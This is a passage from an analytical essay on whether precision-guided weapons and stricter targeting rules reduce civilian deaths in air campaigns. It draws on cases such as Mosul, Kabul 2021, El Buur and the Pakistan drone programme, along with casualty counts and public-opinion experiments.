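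The multiple of 31 may be too high for the whole war, because people lived in all three areas, and a strike on an oil tanker in the desert is less likely to kill a bystander. But the official rate could be right only if almost none of the strikes outside those areas killed civilians. In *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, Andresen relies on their work when he calls the undercounting systematic, although he sees no evidence that the strikes were generally unlawful.

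Airwars, a monitoring group in London, covers the whole campaign by comparing local reports with the coalition's announcements. It estimates that coalition strikes in Iraq and Syria killed between 8,252 and 13,157 civilians, while the coalition counts about 1,400. Over roughly 35,000 strikes, that is one civilian death for every three or four strikes by Airwars's estimate and one for every 25 by the coalition's count.

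Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued in 2017 that outside reports were vastly inflated. He had a point that outside counting is difficult, since Airwars works mostly from a distance, and in a besieged city like Mosul it is often unclear whose shell or bomb brought a house down. But Khan and Gopal's survey is a good reason to think the true figure is closer to Airwars' range. Even the coalition's count gives about 12 deaths per thousand weapons, roughly the 1991 rate, so neither count shows a fall.

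Somalia has the proportionally widest gap between official and independent counts of civilian deaths. By March 2019, Africa Command had reported 110 strikes that killed 800 fighters and no civilians. That month, Amnesty published an investigation of five of those strikes, all in Lower Shabelle, the region around the capital. It found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths. The command told Sperber (2019, *Death From Above*) that Amnesty's report did not accurately reflect its record, but said it could not explain why without revealing intelligence methods. Within weeks, the command admitted that an earlier strike in a different part of the country had killed a woman and a child.

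Amnesty's finding of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes is enough to refute a count of zero, but it can't be used to estimate a national rate, because Amnesty could investigate only where it could reach witnesses. Multiplying the average of 2.8 deaths per strike by 110 strikes would give 308, which is meaningless. New America and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which track the strikes, put total civilian deaths since 2003 at up to 53 and up to 58, respectively.

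### What comparisons between wars can show

The rate was low in 1991 in large part because much of the bombing targeted Iraqi troops dug into the desert, where even a bomb that missed by 300 metres was unlikely to kill a civilian. Islamic State fought from inside cities, so comparing the two wars mixes the effect of the weapons with the effect of where they were used.

Suppose that every thousand unguided bombs kill 10 civilians in open country and 100 in towns, and that guidance halves both rates. An air force that drops a tenth of its unguided bombs on towns will kill 19 civilians per thousand bombs. If it switches to guided bombs and drops half of them on towns, it will kill 27.5 per thousand. The average rises by nearly half, even though guidance halves the rate in each setting, because a larger share of the bombs fall on towns. The imaginary hospital in the previous section showed the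 same effect in reverse, because its cases became easier.

Guidance may have caused the shift towards towns. Conetta suspects that air forces "spend down" their improved safety by attacking targets they would once have left alone. NATO added military industry and news media to its target list as the Kosovo campaign went on, so even one campaign's average covers several kinds of bombing. The Air Force analysts who used Human Rights Watch's data found that strikes on buildings were considerably more likely to involve civilian casualties, probably because crews cannot see who is inside.

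A few strikes can also account for a large share of total deaths. In February 1991, two laser-guided bombs hit their intended target, the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, and killed about 400 civilians. Those two bombs, out of 229,000 weapons, caused around one in seven of the deaths in the table's first row.

Comparisons between wars can therefore rule out the simple claim that a higher share of guided weapons brings a lower civilian death rate. They cannot show what would have happened in Mosul or Kabul with unguided bombs, though the results would very likely have been worse. Showing that would require comparing strikes on similar targets in the same war with different weapons.

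Cluster bombs in Kosovo allow a rough comparison, though of warhead types and not of guidance. A cluster bomb opens in the air and scatters hundreds of small bomblets. American and British aircraft dropped about 1,600 of them, to which Human Rights Watch attributed between 90 and 150 civilian deaths, or 55 to 95 per thousand bombs. All the other weapons together killed fewer than 20 civilians per thousand. Some of that difference must come from the decision to use cluster bombs in populated places, but the scatter of the bomblets surely matters too. In Iraq four years later, by Conetta's count, three-quarters of the cluster bombs were guided. Guidance brought the canister to the right spot, but the bomblets still spread over about 20 acres.

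## Why do accurate weapons still kill civilians, and what has reduced it?

Guidance corrects a weapon's flight, the last minute or so of a strike. Most of the mistakes that kill civilians happen earlier, when people choose a target and judge who is there. Rules about when a commander may approve a strike affect those earlier decisions, and there is some evidence, not all of it strong, that stricter rules have saved lives.

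### From intelligence to impact

In an article for Just Security, an American website on law and national security, people who had served in military operations described how the US military plans a strike. Analysts first collect reports on a person or building and argue that the target is worth attacking. Planners check the target against a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools, mosques and embassies. They also check a second list of places that pilots may attack only under certain conditions, such as at night.

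Somebody then has to confirm, usually with "reasonable certainty", that the target is what the analysts think it is. The military calls this positive identification. Where no soldier can see the target, the rules may require two separate pieces of evidence, such as an intercepted phone call and earlier intelligence about a meeting in the building. If a drone crew follows a man and loses him in a market, they must identify him again before anybody fires.

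Next, planners check whether any civilians or homes are close enough for the chosen warhead to harm. If so, they work through a series of fixes. They can set the fuse so that the bomb goes off inside the building and the walls absorb some of the blast, bring the aircraft in from a direction that throws fragments away from the neighbours, or aim at the corner of the roof farthest from them. If civilians are still in range, planners calculate an expected number of casualties from the population density, the strength of the buildings and the time of day.

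The more civilians a strike is expected to kill, the more senior the officer who must approve it. A strike expected to kill two civilians might need a one-star general's approval, for example. A lawyer also reviews the plan, because an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Legality depends on what commanders knew or should have known beforehand, so a strike can kill a whole family and still be lawful.

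| Step | What people do | What better guidance changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Decide that a person or building is worth attacking | Nothing |
| Confirming who is there | Identify the target and look for civilians | Nothing |
| Estimating the harm | Predict how many bystanders the blast will reach | The blast is more likely to be where the planners expect it |
| Choosing the weapon | Pick the warhead, fuse and direction of attack | A smaller warhead can do the job |
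| Striking | Release the weapon and steer it | The weapon lands much closer to the aim point |
| Checking afterwards | Find out who died and why | Nothing |

If a crew sees only four men in a truck and misses a child, the planners will expect no civilian deaths, and their choice of fuse or warhead will not protect the child.

Armed forces often do little to investigate civilian casualties, so they have few chances to learn from their mistakes. Researchers reviewed 228 official American investigations into civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. Military investigators had inspected the site in 16% of cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%.

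### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The missile that killed ten civilians in Kabul hit the car the crew had aimed at. Three days earlier, an attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 American troops, and US forces were looking for the next attacker. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a team in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours while a drone tracked Zemari Ahmadi driving around the city. CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians in war, listed the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five other children. Seven were under 18, and the youngest was two.

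The US military admitted the mistake on 17 September. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then ordered a second inquiry by somebody outside the chain of command that had planned the strike. Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, had 45 days to carry it out and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes, so an ordinary stop can look like part of a plot to somebody who already thinks the driver is a bomber.

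Said also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He noted that he had weeks to study the data, while the team had only hours. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, with no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. The Pentagon published a fact sheet but kept the report classified, so outsiders cannot check which assumptions the team made or who could have challenged them.

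Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this "very unique" one, which a team had carried out in a hurry under threat of another attack. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued that his own account raised doubts about the whole method of picking targets from the air. The hurry was unusual, but a strike in Somalia three years earlier had gone wrong in much the same way after months of preparation.

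### El Buur, 1 April 2018

Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, was travelling with her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, to visit her brother. They got a lift in a pickup truck near El Buur, in central Somalia. An American special operations team was watching the truck by drone and logged everyone who got in as an adult male.

The Intercept (2023) obtained the military's investigation of the strike, the first such document on an American drone strike in Africa to become public. Before the strike, the analysts argued about whether the truck held four people or five. Their most experienced colleague counted six after watching the video many times. Three Somali government sources said there were seven, including the driver, who was a local al-Shabaab official, and a student going home for the holidays.

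The first missile hit the truck but did not kill everyone. The team saw what they took to be one man running away and fired again, killing Luul and Mariam about 200 feet down the road. The next day, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. It admitted the civilian deaths a year later and blamed the delay on a reporting error.

The investigating officer concluded that "time was the biggest factor" in the team's mistaking Luul for a man. The team felt pressure to strike as quickly as possible, although the public parts of the file do not explain why. Some members had never analysed drone video before, and the unit had lost many experienced people because of a contracting problem. The officer recommended reminding every shift that accuracy matters more than speed. He also found that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement and that nothing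 in the procedures had caused the misidentification.

That last finding is hard to accept because the same officer had found that inexperienced analysts were rushed and that nobody tracked how much experience each had in the area. Sarah Harrison, a Pentagon lawyer at the time, asked why the team had not reassessed the risk to civilians before firing the second missile. By then a person could be seen running in the open in daylight. Luul was wearing a jilbab, a loose garment that covers everything except the face, hands and feet, and her brother does not believe anyone could have taken her for a man.

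### Strikes that never happen

Critics might be choosing the worst cases. Contributors to Just Security argue that focusing on strikes that went wrong distorts the sense of scale, because it neglects the ones where precautions worked. News reports rarely cover a crew that waits an hour for a family to leave, or a planner who rejects a target because it is next to a school. They also point out that some fighters operate among civilians on purpose, and that Human Rights Watch, often a critic, has called the military's method for estimating casualties its best means of minimising them.

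This reply is strong, because a cancelled strike leaves no casualties to count. If an air force cancels nine dangerous strikes for each one it carries out, studying only the strikes it carries out will make its procedures seem useless. But only armed forces could count the cancelled strikes, and they seldom publish the numbers, so outsiders cannot check how large the benefit is.

The reply also supports the view that rules matter more than weapons. It credits people who identify targets, estimate civilian harm and refuse strikes with sparing civilians, with technology helping them. It adds that civilians are in most danger when there is little time to deliberate, which fits the strikes in both Kabul and El Buur. However, it says that many of these procedures would not work in a large war against a well-armed enemy.

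Single cases can't show how much the rules matter, but the American drone campaign in Pakistan allows a comparison of many strikes before and after the rules changed.

### The "near certainty" rule in Pakistan

Under George W. Bush, American drone crews in Pakistan worked to a standard of reasonable certainty that allowed for some civilian deaths. They sometimes struck people whose names they didn't know because of their behaviour, which could include doing jumping jacks at a suspected training camp. In May 2013, Barack Obama announced a stricter policy for strikes outside recognised war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. There had to be near certainty that the crew had the right person and that no civilian would be harmed.

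Raman, Lushenko and Kreps estimated the effect of this change in *Double Standards* (2021). They used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's record of strikes, which is based on news reports and official statements, and took the midpoint between its lowest and highest death counts. They concluded from interviews with two former officials, one of whom had helped write the standard, that it took effect long before Obama announced it. A statistical search for a sudden change in the death counts pointed to July 2011.

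| Pakistan, monthly averages | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of the dead who were not civilians | 69% | 95% |

Total harm (H = N × h) fell by 86%, as the number of strikes a month (N) fell by 39% and deaths per strike (h) fell by 77%. About seven civilians a month would still have died if only the number of strikes had changed, compared with about three if only deaths per strike had changed, so most of the improvement came from the drop in deaths per strike.

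A before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule from a decline that was already under way. Raman and colleagues therefore used a method called regression discontinuity, which fits one trend line to the months before the cutoff and another to the months after, then measures the gap where they meet. In its basic form the model is

y = α + βC + f(t) + ε

where y is civilian deaths in a month, C is 0 before July 2011 and 1 afterwards, f(t) is the trend over time and ε is the leftover noise. The α is a constant, and β is the sudden change at the cutoff, which they attribute to the rule.

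Using 22 months on each side of the cutoff, the estimated drop was 11 to 13 civilian deaths a month, or almost all of them. Using 48 months on each side, it was 8.5 to 9.5. Deaths per strike fell by an estimated two. Neither the number of strikes nor the number of militants killed changed abruptly at the cutoff, which counts against the idea that the Americans had stopped attacking. In a simulation that gave later strikes the death tolls of earlier ones, the rule saved about 320 lives.

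These estimates are weaker than they look. In the most cautious version of the calculation, a drop this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time with the shorter window and 14% with the longer one, both above the usual 5% threshold. When Raman and colleagues analysed strikes one by one instead of month by month, they found no significant break at the cutoff, which is also what a gradual improvement would produce. If strikes were already becoming safer, the simulation credits the rule with lives that would have been saved anyway.

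The cutoff date is also a problem, because choosing it partly for the drop in deaths there makes the drop look more convincing than it is. Other things changed at about that time, too. American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan on 2 May 2011, and relations between the two governments broke down badly afterwards. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that militants may have become more careful and that the most dangerous leaders were already dead. They wanted to compare Pakistan with Afghanistan, where the rule did not apply, but lacked good enough data.

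Drones and their sensors may also have improved, though the basic weapon, a small missile fired from a slow aircraft that can watch for hours, was the same before and after the stricter rule. Raman and colleagues argue that better technology saves civilians only when the rules require crews to use it for that purpose. The large, lasting fall in deaths per strike suggests that the stricter rule helped, but there is too little evidence to say how much of the 77% fall it caused.

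Strict rules can also increase deaths among soldiers. In July 2009, Stanley McChrystal, then the top commander in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on homes, and he later proposed a medal for "courageous restraint". According to Raman and colleagues, his initiative saved civilians, but more American troops died and it soon collapsed.

### Looser rules in Somalia

In March 2017, Donald Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which freed commanders there from the near-certainty rule. Officers in the field could now approve strikes that had needed high-level permission. Bolduc, who still led American special forces in Africa, told The Intercept that "the burden of proof as to who could be targeted" had changed dramatically, and that the command carried out strikes it would not have made before.

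US forces made 14 air strikes in Somalia in 2016, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. To keep total civilian deaths level, each strike in 2019 would have had to kill 78% fewer civilians on average than in 2016. A looser standard of proof seems unlikely to have had that effect, particularly as the military was still using the same sort of drones and missiles.

The Somali evidence does not show whether each strike became deadlier, or by how much. Airwars estimated that American attacks killed between 71 and 139 Somali civilians from 2007 to early 2020, but that total does not separate deaths before the rules changed from deaths after. Strikes might also have increased without the rule change, since al-Shabaab remained strong and the new administration wanted to fight it harder. An analyst who worked on the strikes said that new awards for drone operators encouraged some people to attack more.

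Just Security's contributors wrote that the Trump administration had kept the near-certainty standard, but a review under Joe Biden reportedly found that in some countries commanders had enforced it only for women and children and applied a lower standard to men. If so, the protection depended on an analyst recognising a woman on a drone video, which the team at El Buur failed to do.

The US loosened its rules again in February 2025, when Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, signed a directive removing restrictions the Biden administration had imposed on drone strikes, according to The Guardian (2026). Nine months later, bombs hit Jamaame in southern Somalia, where one resident said they had destroyed at least 18 homes.

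### Outside scrutiny in Yemen

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out more than 25,000 air raids on Yemen between 2015 and 2022, in a war against the Houthi movement. By the Yemen Data Project's count, over a third hit civilian sites, including farms, markets, hospitals and water systems. The project could not identify the intended targets of another 39%.

In *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, Bales and Mutschler argue that bombing civilian targets in Houthi areas was a strategy to make life there unliveable, and that guided weapons made it practical. An air force would not waste a load of unguided bombs on a well, but one guided bomb will destroy it. The planners chose civilian targets and the weapons hit them without any mistake, so greater accuracy made the civilians' situation worse.

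Fewer civilians were harmed when outside attention was greater. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018, foreign governments began to examine Saudi conduct more closely. Bales and Mutschler found that attacks on civilians declined for a time, then rose again when United Nations monitoring weakened. They also note that Saudi and Emirati pilots kept more closely to military targets in Syria, where they used American intelligence and followed American targeting rules.

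The Yemeni pattern is suggestive, but it comes from one war, and the rise and fall had other possible causes. For instance, the two sides agreed a truce around the port of Hodeidah two months after Khashoggi's death, which reduced the fighting there. In Syria, the pilots were attacking a different enemy for a different purpose. Still, the air forces and much of their equipment were the same, so the weapons cannot explain why the air forces behaved so differently in the two wars.

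Bales and Mutschler conclude that political systems, rather than precision, create restraint. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that air forces take more care when someone who can penalize them is watching. They also accept that democracies can loosen their protections for civilians, and give Israel and the United States as examples.

### The American plan of 2022

In August 2022, the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It followed a series of official studies and a New York Times investigation by Azmat Khan, who analysed 1,311 military reports on alleged civilian casualties and found no disciplinary action in any of them. The plan addressed the steps in an attack that weapon guidance does not improve. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper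 analysis of the risks before an attack. Some of the new staff acted as a "red team", whose job was to argue against a proposed strike.

The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the department was supposed to finish by the end of September 2025. Under the plan, the department created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, put advisers in the regional commands and began work on a database of incidents. Congress wrote the center into law. Progress was slow. DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024.

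Early in 2025, Hegseth asked the military's top commanders whether to cut the civilian-protection programme's staff by 65%, reduce it to a small central office or abolish it. Nine chose the 65% cut and two asked to keep the whole programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wanted to keep all 16 of its advisers. It warned that losing them would increase the risk of "target misidentification" and make its operations less effective, but it was left with one.

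The department's civilian protection staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the centre went from 40 people to nine, and that the Pentagon scrapped the database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. By April 2026, Hegseth had still not formally announced a decision on the programme. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer be following its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

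The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by American operations in 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett argue in *From Promise to Peril* (2026) that the cuts contributed to higher casualties, citing strikes on a migrant detention centre in Yemen and a school in Minab, Iran. Former officials told Allam that the plan would almost certainly have reduced the harm.

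They may well be right, but the evidence is mostly timing. Two strikes caused more than half of the deaths in Yemen in 2025, and both could have gone wrong even with a full staff. The plan was also never finished, so there is no period when it was fully working to compare with the years before or after. Central Command's warning is probably better evidence, because it came from officers who wanted to strike effectively and had seen the advisers at work.

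In April 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about 35% of the original staff, and the commanders endorsed the idea. The department was still considering it at the end of August. In September, a group of countries that the United States had helped to found met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. No American delegation attended, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

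## Do accurate weapons lead to more strikes?

Stricter rules can lower the number of civilians who die in each strike, but total deaths also depend on how many strikes there are. Accurate weapons could raise that number in several ways. Leaders may resort to force more readily when they expect it to kill few civilians and few of their own soldiers. Commanders may accept targets in crowded places that they would once have refused. And if a bomb lands where the crew aimed it but fails to achieve its purpose, the crew may drop another.

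All of this probably happens to some extent. But the number of American strikes has risen and fallen sharply while the weapons stayed much the same, so accuracy can explain little of the change from year to year. Accuracy probably matters more to whether a campaign is possible at all.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is an insurance term for the way people may take less care to avoid a loss when somebody else will pay for it. John Kaag, a philosopher, and Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of the near-certainty rule in Pakistan, argue that armed drones affect governments in the same way. A government that wanted to kill somebody abroad used to have to risk its own soldiers. If the enemy killed or captured them, voters would blame the government, and the other side might retaliate. In their view, drones remove most of these risks, so leaders use force more often, and the people in danger live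 in another country and have no vote. Walsh and Schulzke set out and tested this argument in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018).

Drones could lead to more strikes because they are selective, meaning they can watch one car or building for hours and then hit it, or because they keep their pilots out of danger. Only the first reason has to do with accuracy. A fighter jet with laser-guided bombs is also accurate, but the enemy might shoot down its crew. A rise in drone strikes could therefore be due to the pilots' safety, even if accuracy made no difference.

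Serle and Purkiss (2017) counted American strikes for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Their figures and later ones for Somalia show how much the number of strikes can change.

| Country | Earlier year | Later year | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 128 (2010) | 3 (2016) | Stricter rules, the death of Osama bin Laden and a breach between the two governments |
| Yemen | about 40 (2016) | 125 (2017) | Exemption of some provinces from the stricter rules |
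| Somalia | 14 (2016) | 63 (2019) | Exemption of some areas from the stricter rules |
| Somalia | 63 (2019) | 124 (2025) | New limits under Joe Biden, which Donald Trump's administration then removed |

American forces had accurate missiles throughout these years, so accuracy cannot explain why strikes fell by 98% in Pakistan while they rose almost ninefold in Somalia. The think tank New America counted 124 strikes on Somalia in 2025, more than George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Joe Biden ordered there in their combined 20 years in office (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

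The timing fits the rule changes better in Yemen than in Somalia. When news of the 2017 exemption came out, 30 strikes hit Yemen within a month. In Somalia the increase did not begin until July, and the general in charge, Thomas Waldhauser, had said he would keep the near-certainty standard for civilians even though he no longer needed White House approval.

These counts are compatible with Kaag and Kreps's argument that drones make force easier to use, since a president can respond by using a lot of force or very little. But it is hard to imagine Obama sending soldiers on 128 raids in one year into Pakistan, a country with which the United States was not at war. He had won office promising to wind down the large troop deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he then expanded the drone campaign he inherited. Without such a weapon, the figure for 2010 would probably have been close to zero.

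There is some evidence that leaders choose weapons with voters in mind. Chavez and Gannon (2023) examined American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use higher-tech means of force. The moral-hazard argument predicts this, but the finding concerns which means a president picks, so drones and missiles could have replaced troops in operations that would have gone ahead anyway. An article on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, makes a circumstantial case that drones lower the threshold for conflict, but concedes that nobody can prove it.

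### Would voters support more strikes?

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones make the public careless about using force. They gave about 1,150 Americans an invented news story in which US forces planned to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. The attack would involve drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, depending on the version. Some participants read that the alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers, would probably work, and others read that they would probably fail.

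Good alternatives made people 10% to 20% less likely to support the attack, whichever method it used. Readers of the drone story cared about the alternatives about as much as everyone else did, though they should have cared little if drones made war seem to require no sacrifice.

Across their experiments, Walsh and Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. The difference was about as large as the effect of other known influences, such as the chance of success, and they attribute it mainly to the safety of American personnel. Participants did not expect drones to succeed more often than jets or infantry, which suggests that greater accuracy was not what attracted them to drones.

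Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view in *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016) after asking 2,148 Americans about hypothetical strikes. When the enemy had strong air defences, 58% chose an uncrewed aircraft, compared with 23% when it had none. For targets of little value to national security, respondents mostly wanted no strike by any aircraft. The researchers estimated that the option of a drone might add only 10% to 15% to approval for air strikes.

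Drones may also keep some conflicts small. In another CNAS experiment, *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, 64% of American respondents wanted to shoot down an enemy aircraft after losing a crewed plane over disputed territory, but only 23% did after losing a drone. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) found the same restraint in crisis games with national security professionals. He also notes that Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later. Drones might therefore lead to more first strikes but fewer large wars, and nobody has good data on the balance between the two.

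### Higher expectations of precise weapons

People who believe weapons are precise might also expect more of them. Walsh (2015), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, found that people who had read about a precise weapon were less tolerant of civilian deaths than people who had read about other weapons, although the strikes had the same outcome.

His book with Schulzke describes one such experiment, from 2013. Participants read about a planned American attack on insurgent hideouts near civilian homes in Pakistan. The story gave the share of civilians among the dead in similar attacks, and this share varied between versions. All participants then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

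| Weapon in the story | Civilian share of deaths in similar attacks | Opposition to the plan beforehand (1 to 4) | Change in dissatisfaction after the news (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with accurate missiles | 3% | 2.36 | up 0.63 |
| Crewed aircraft with accurate missiles | 3% | 2.32 | up 0.59 |
| Bombs from high altitude | 35% | 3.01 | down 0.09 |
| Bombs from high altitude | 50% | 3.14 | down 0.09 |

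People who expected a clean strike were disappointed, while those who expected a bloody one hardly changed their minds. People who had read about the drone also wanted to pay the victims' families slightly more, about $30,000 on average, than those who had read about the bombs.

Critics of precision can use the same experiment. Before the attack, the promise of few civilian deaths raised support by more than half a point on a four-point scale. Whether the aircraft had a crew made almost no difference, in a story where the insurgents could not shoot at the crew. A leader who wants approval for a strike therefore benefits from describing the weapon as precise, and the description hurts the leader only if the public later finds out that civilians died.

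The public often does not learn about the casualties from strikes, as Khan and Gopal's survey in Iraq showed. Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates for Somalia in 2025, and by 1 December 2026 it had announced at least 104 more strikes there, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The disappointment Walsh measured in his participants cannot restrain a campaign if voters never see its results.

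In a later experiment, Walsh and Schulzke described a planned drone strike in Yemen. Participants supported the strike less when the military could not be sure that it would kill only fighters, and this mattered more to them than whether the targeted group had attacked the United States. People seem to want armed forces to use their precision to spare civilians. But participants in all these experiments read short, clear, invented stories, and most real news about air strikes is longer and less clear.

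### Targets in crowded places

On 4 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Air Force dropped two satellite-guided bombs on the home of Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam Hussein's cousin, known as Chemical Ali. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, said afterwards that his reign of terror had ended, but al-Majid had survived. Fox reports in *Precision Paradox and Myths of Precision Strike in Modern Armed Conflict* that American forces targeted 13 senior Iraqis in this way that March and April. They killed none of them, but did kill more than 100 bystanders.

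An air force whose bombs usually miss by hundreds of metres would hardly try to kill one man in his house. Accuracy made such strikes feasible, and most of those 100 deaths probably would not have happened without it. Conetta's suspicion that air forces "spend down" their safety gains looks right here.

Commanders did not always avoid bombing crowded places. In 1945 they burned whole cities with unguided bombs. By the 1990s Western governments had become much less willing to kill civilians, partly because guided weapons made such deaths look avoidable. Accurate weapons may therefore have allowed strikes in places that these newer standards had ruled out. Any claim that commanders now strike places they once avoided depends heavily on which earlier period is used for comparison.

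The battle of Raqqa, the capital of Islamic State in Syria, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of accurate weapons from that of the military plan. In May 2017, the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, announced that American forces would change from attrition to annihilation and stop the group's fighters from escaping. He said the rules of engagement had not changed. The United States sent few troops and relied on a local ally, the Syrian Democratic Forces, to fight on the ground while it provided air strikes and artillery. Islamic State used the residents as human shields. By October, the fighting had destroyed 14 of the city's 24 neighbourhoods.

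RAND, an American research institute, concluded that the United States had "effectively shifted risk from US military personnel to the civilian population of Raqqa" (quoted in Fox). Guided weapons made that choice easier, because a small American force could not have supported an assault on a city with bombs that might hit its allies. But Washington also decided to surround the fighters instead of letting them leave, which would have made the city dangerous whatever weapons were used.

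### Mosul and the strike that has to be repeated

Fox, a military scholar, thinks accurate strikes can lead to more strikes because they so often hit their targets without having the effect the attacker wanted. The attacker then strikes again or sends in troops, and civilian deaths and damage accumulate. Fox calls this the "Precision Paradox".

His main case is the battle of Mosul, in northern Iraq, where Iraqi forces and the American-led coalition retook the city from Islamic State between October 2016 and July 2017. Islamic State fighters dug tunnels between buildings. When a bomb hit the house they were using, the survivors moved to another nearby, and the coalition had to find them and bomb again. The fighters also forced civilians into the areas of heaviest fighting.

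Other practices also increased the number of strikes. Iraqi units were reluctant to advance against strong resistance, so aircraft hit unimportant objects in "morale strikes" to show them that they had support. The coalition also used "roof knocking", exploding a weapon above a building to warn the people inside before destroying it. Fox judges that roof knocking did not work in Mosul and wasted munitions. The US Army's study group found that destroying buildings did not have a comparable effect on the people fighting from them, and that shrapnel and direct fire drove fighters out more than blast did.

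The battle destroyed more than 40,000 homes. Fox's article cites Pentagon estimates of 320 to 1,400 civilian deaths, and estimates of 10,000 to 11,000 from several non-governmental organisations. The Pentagon's upper figure may be a mix-up, because it matches the coalition's count for the whole campaign in Iraq and Syria. Fox accepts that nobody can tell from public sources how many of these deaths each side caused.

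Fox's account of why strikes are repeated is convincing, but it doesn't show that accuracy causes the repetition. Crews also repeat inaccurate strikes, and far more often. Suppose a bomb that hits a building kills the fighters inside one time in three. If guided bombs hit nine times in ten, the crew will need about three bombs on average. If unguided bombs hit one time in 20, it will need 60. Fox cites an estimate from the Gulf War that one tonne of guided weapons replaced 12 to 20 tonnes of unguided ones, though he treats it as a single data point.

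Repeated strikes make a guided campaign deadlier than its supporters promise, but the same campaign with unguided bombs would be deadlier still. Fox's argument counts against accurate weapons only if commanders without them would have fought differently, perhaps by besieging the city, offering the fighters a way out, or waiting. He acknowledges that nobody can refight Mosul with unguided weapons, so he calls the paradox a rule of thumb, not a law.

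Some of his wider claims are too strong. He writes that history offers no case in which precision strikes brought a war to a timely end, but NATO's 1995 bombing in Bosnia is at least a candidate. It lasted under a month, most of the American weapons were guided, and the warring parties agreed a peace deal that November. A ground offensive by Croatian and Bosnian forces also helped end the war.

Fox's argument about supply is stronger. Guided weapons are expensive, and long campaigns use them up faster than factories replace them, so armed forces have to slow down or go back to unguided bombs. This limits how far accuracy can raise the number of strikes, at least until the weapons become cheap.

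### What the strikes replaced

Accurate strikes lower total deaths only when enough of them replace something deadlier, which is the displacement condition set out earlier. Supporters of drones usually have a ground war in mind as the deadlier alternative. Walsh and Schulzke note that critics blame drones for as many as 800 civilian casualties in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, while the US military estimates around 66,000 civilian deaths in Iraq between 2004 and 2009.

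That gap is large, but the figures are not directly comparable. Insurgents and militias killed many of the people counted in the Iraqi figure, and Iraq saw far more fighting than the places where drones operated. More importantly, hardly anyone was proposing to invade Somalia in 2025, so most of the 124 strikes there probably replaced no American ground operation. Some may have replaced fighting by Somali troops, who call for air support against al-Shabaab.

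In Mosul and Raqqa, the strikes accompanied a ground assault. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes Mosul as a siege in which the US Army largely left the ground combat to a local partner. Air power there mainly replaced American infantry. It is unclear whether American infantry would have killed fewer civilians than the bombs did. Soldiers on the spot can see who is in a house, but they also call in artillery when someone shoots at them.

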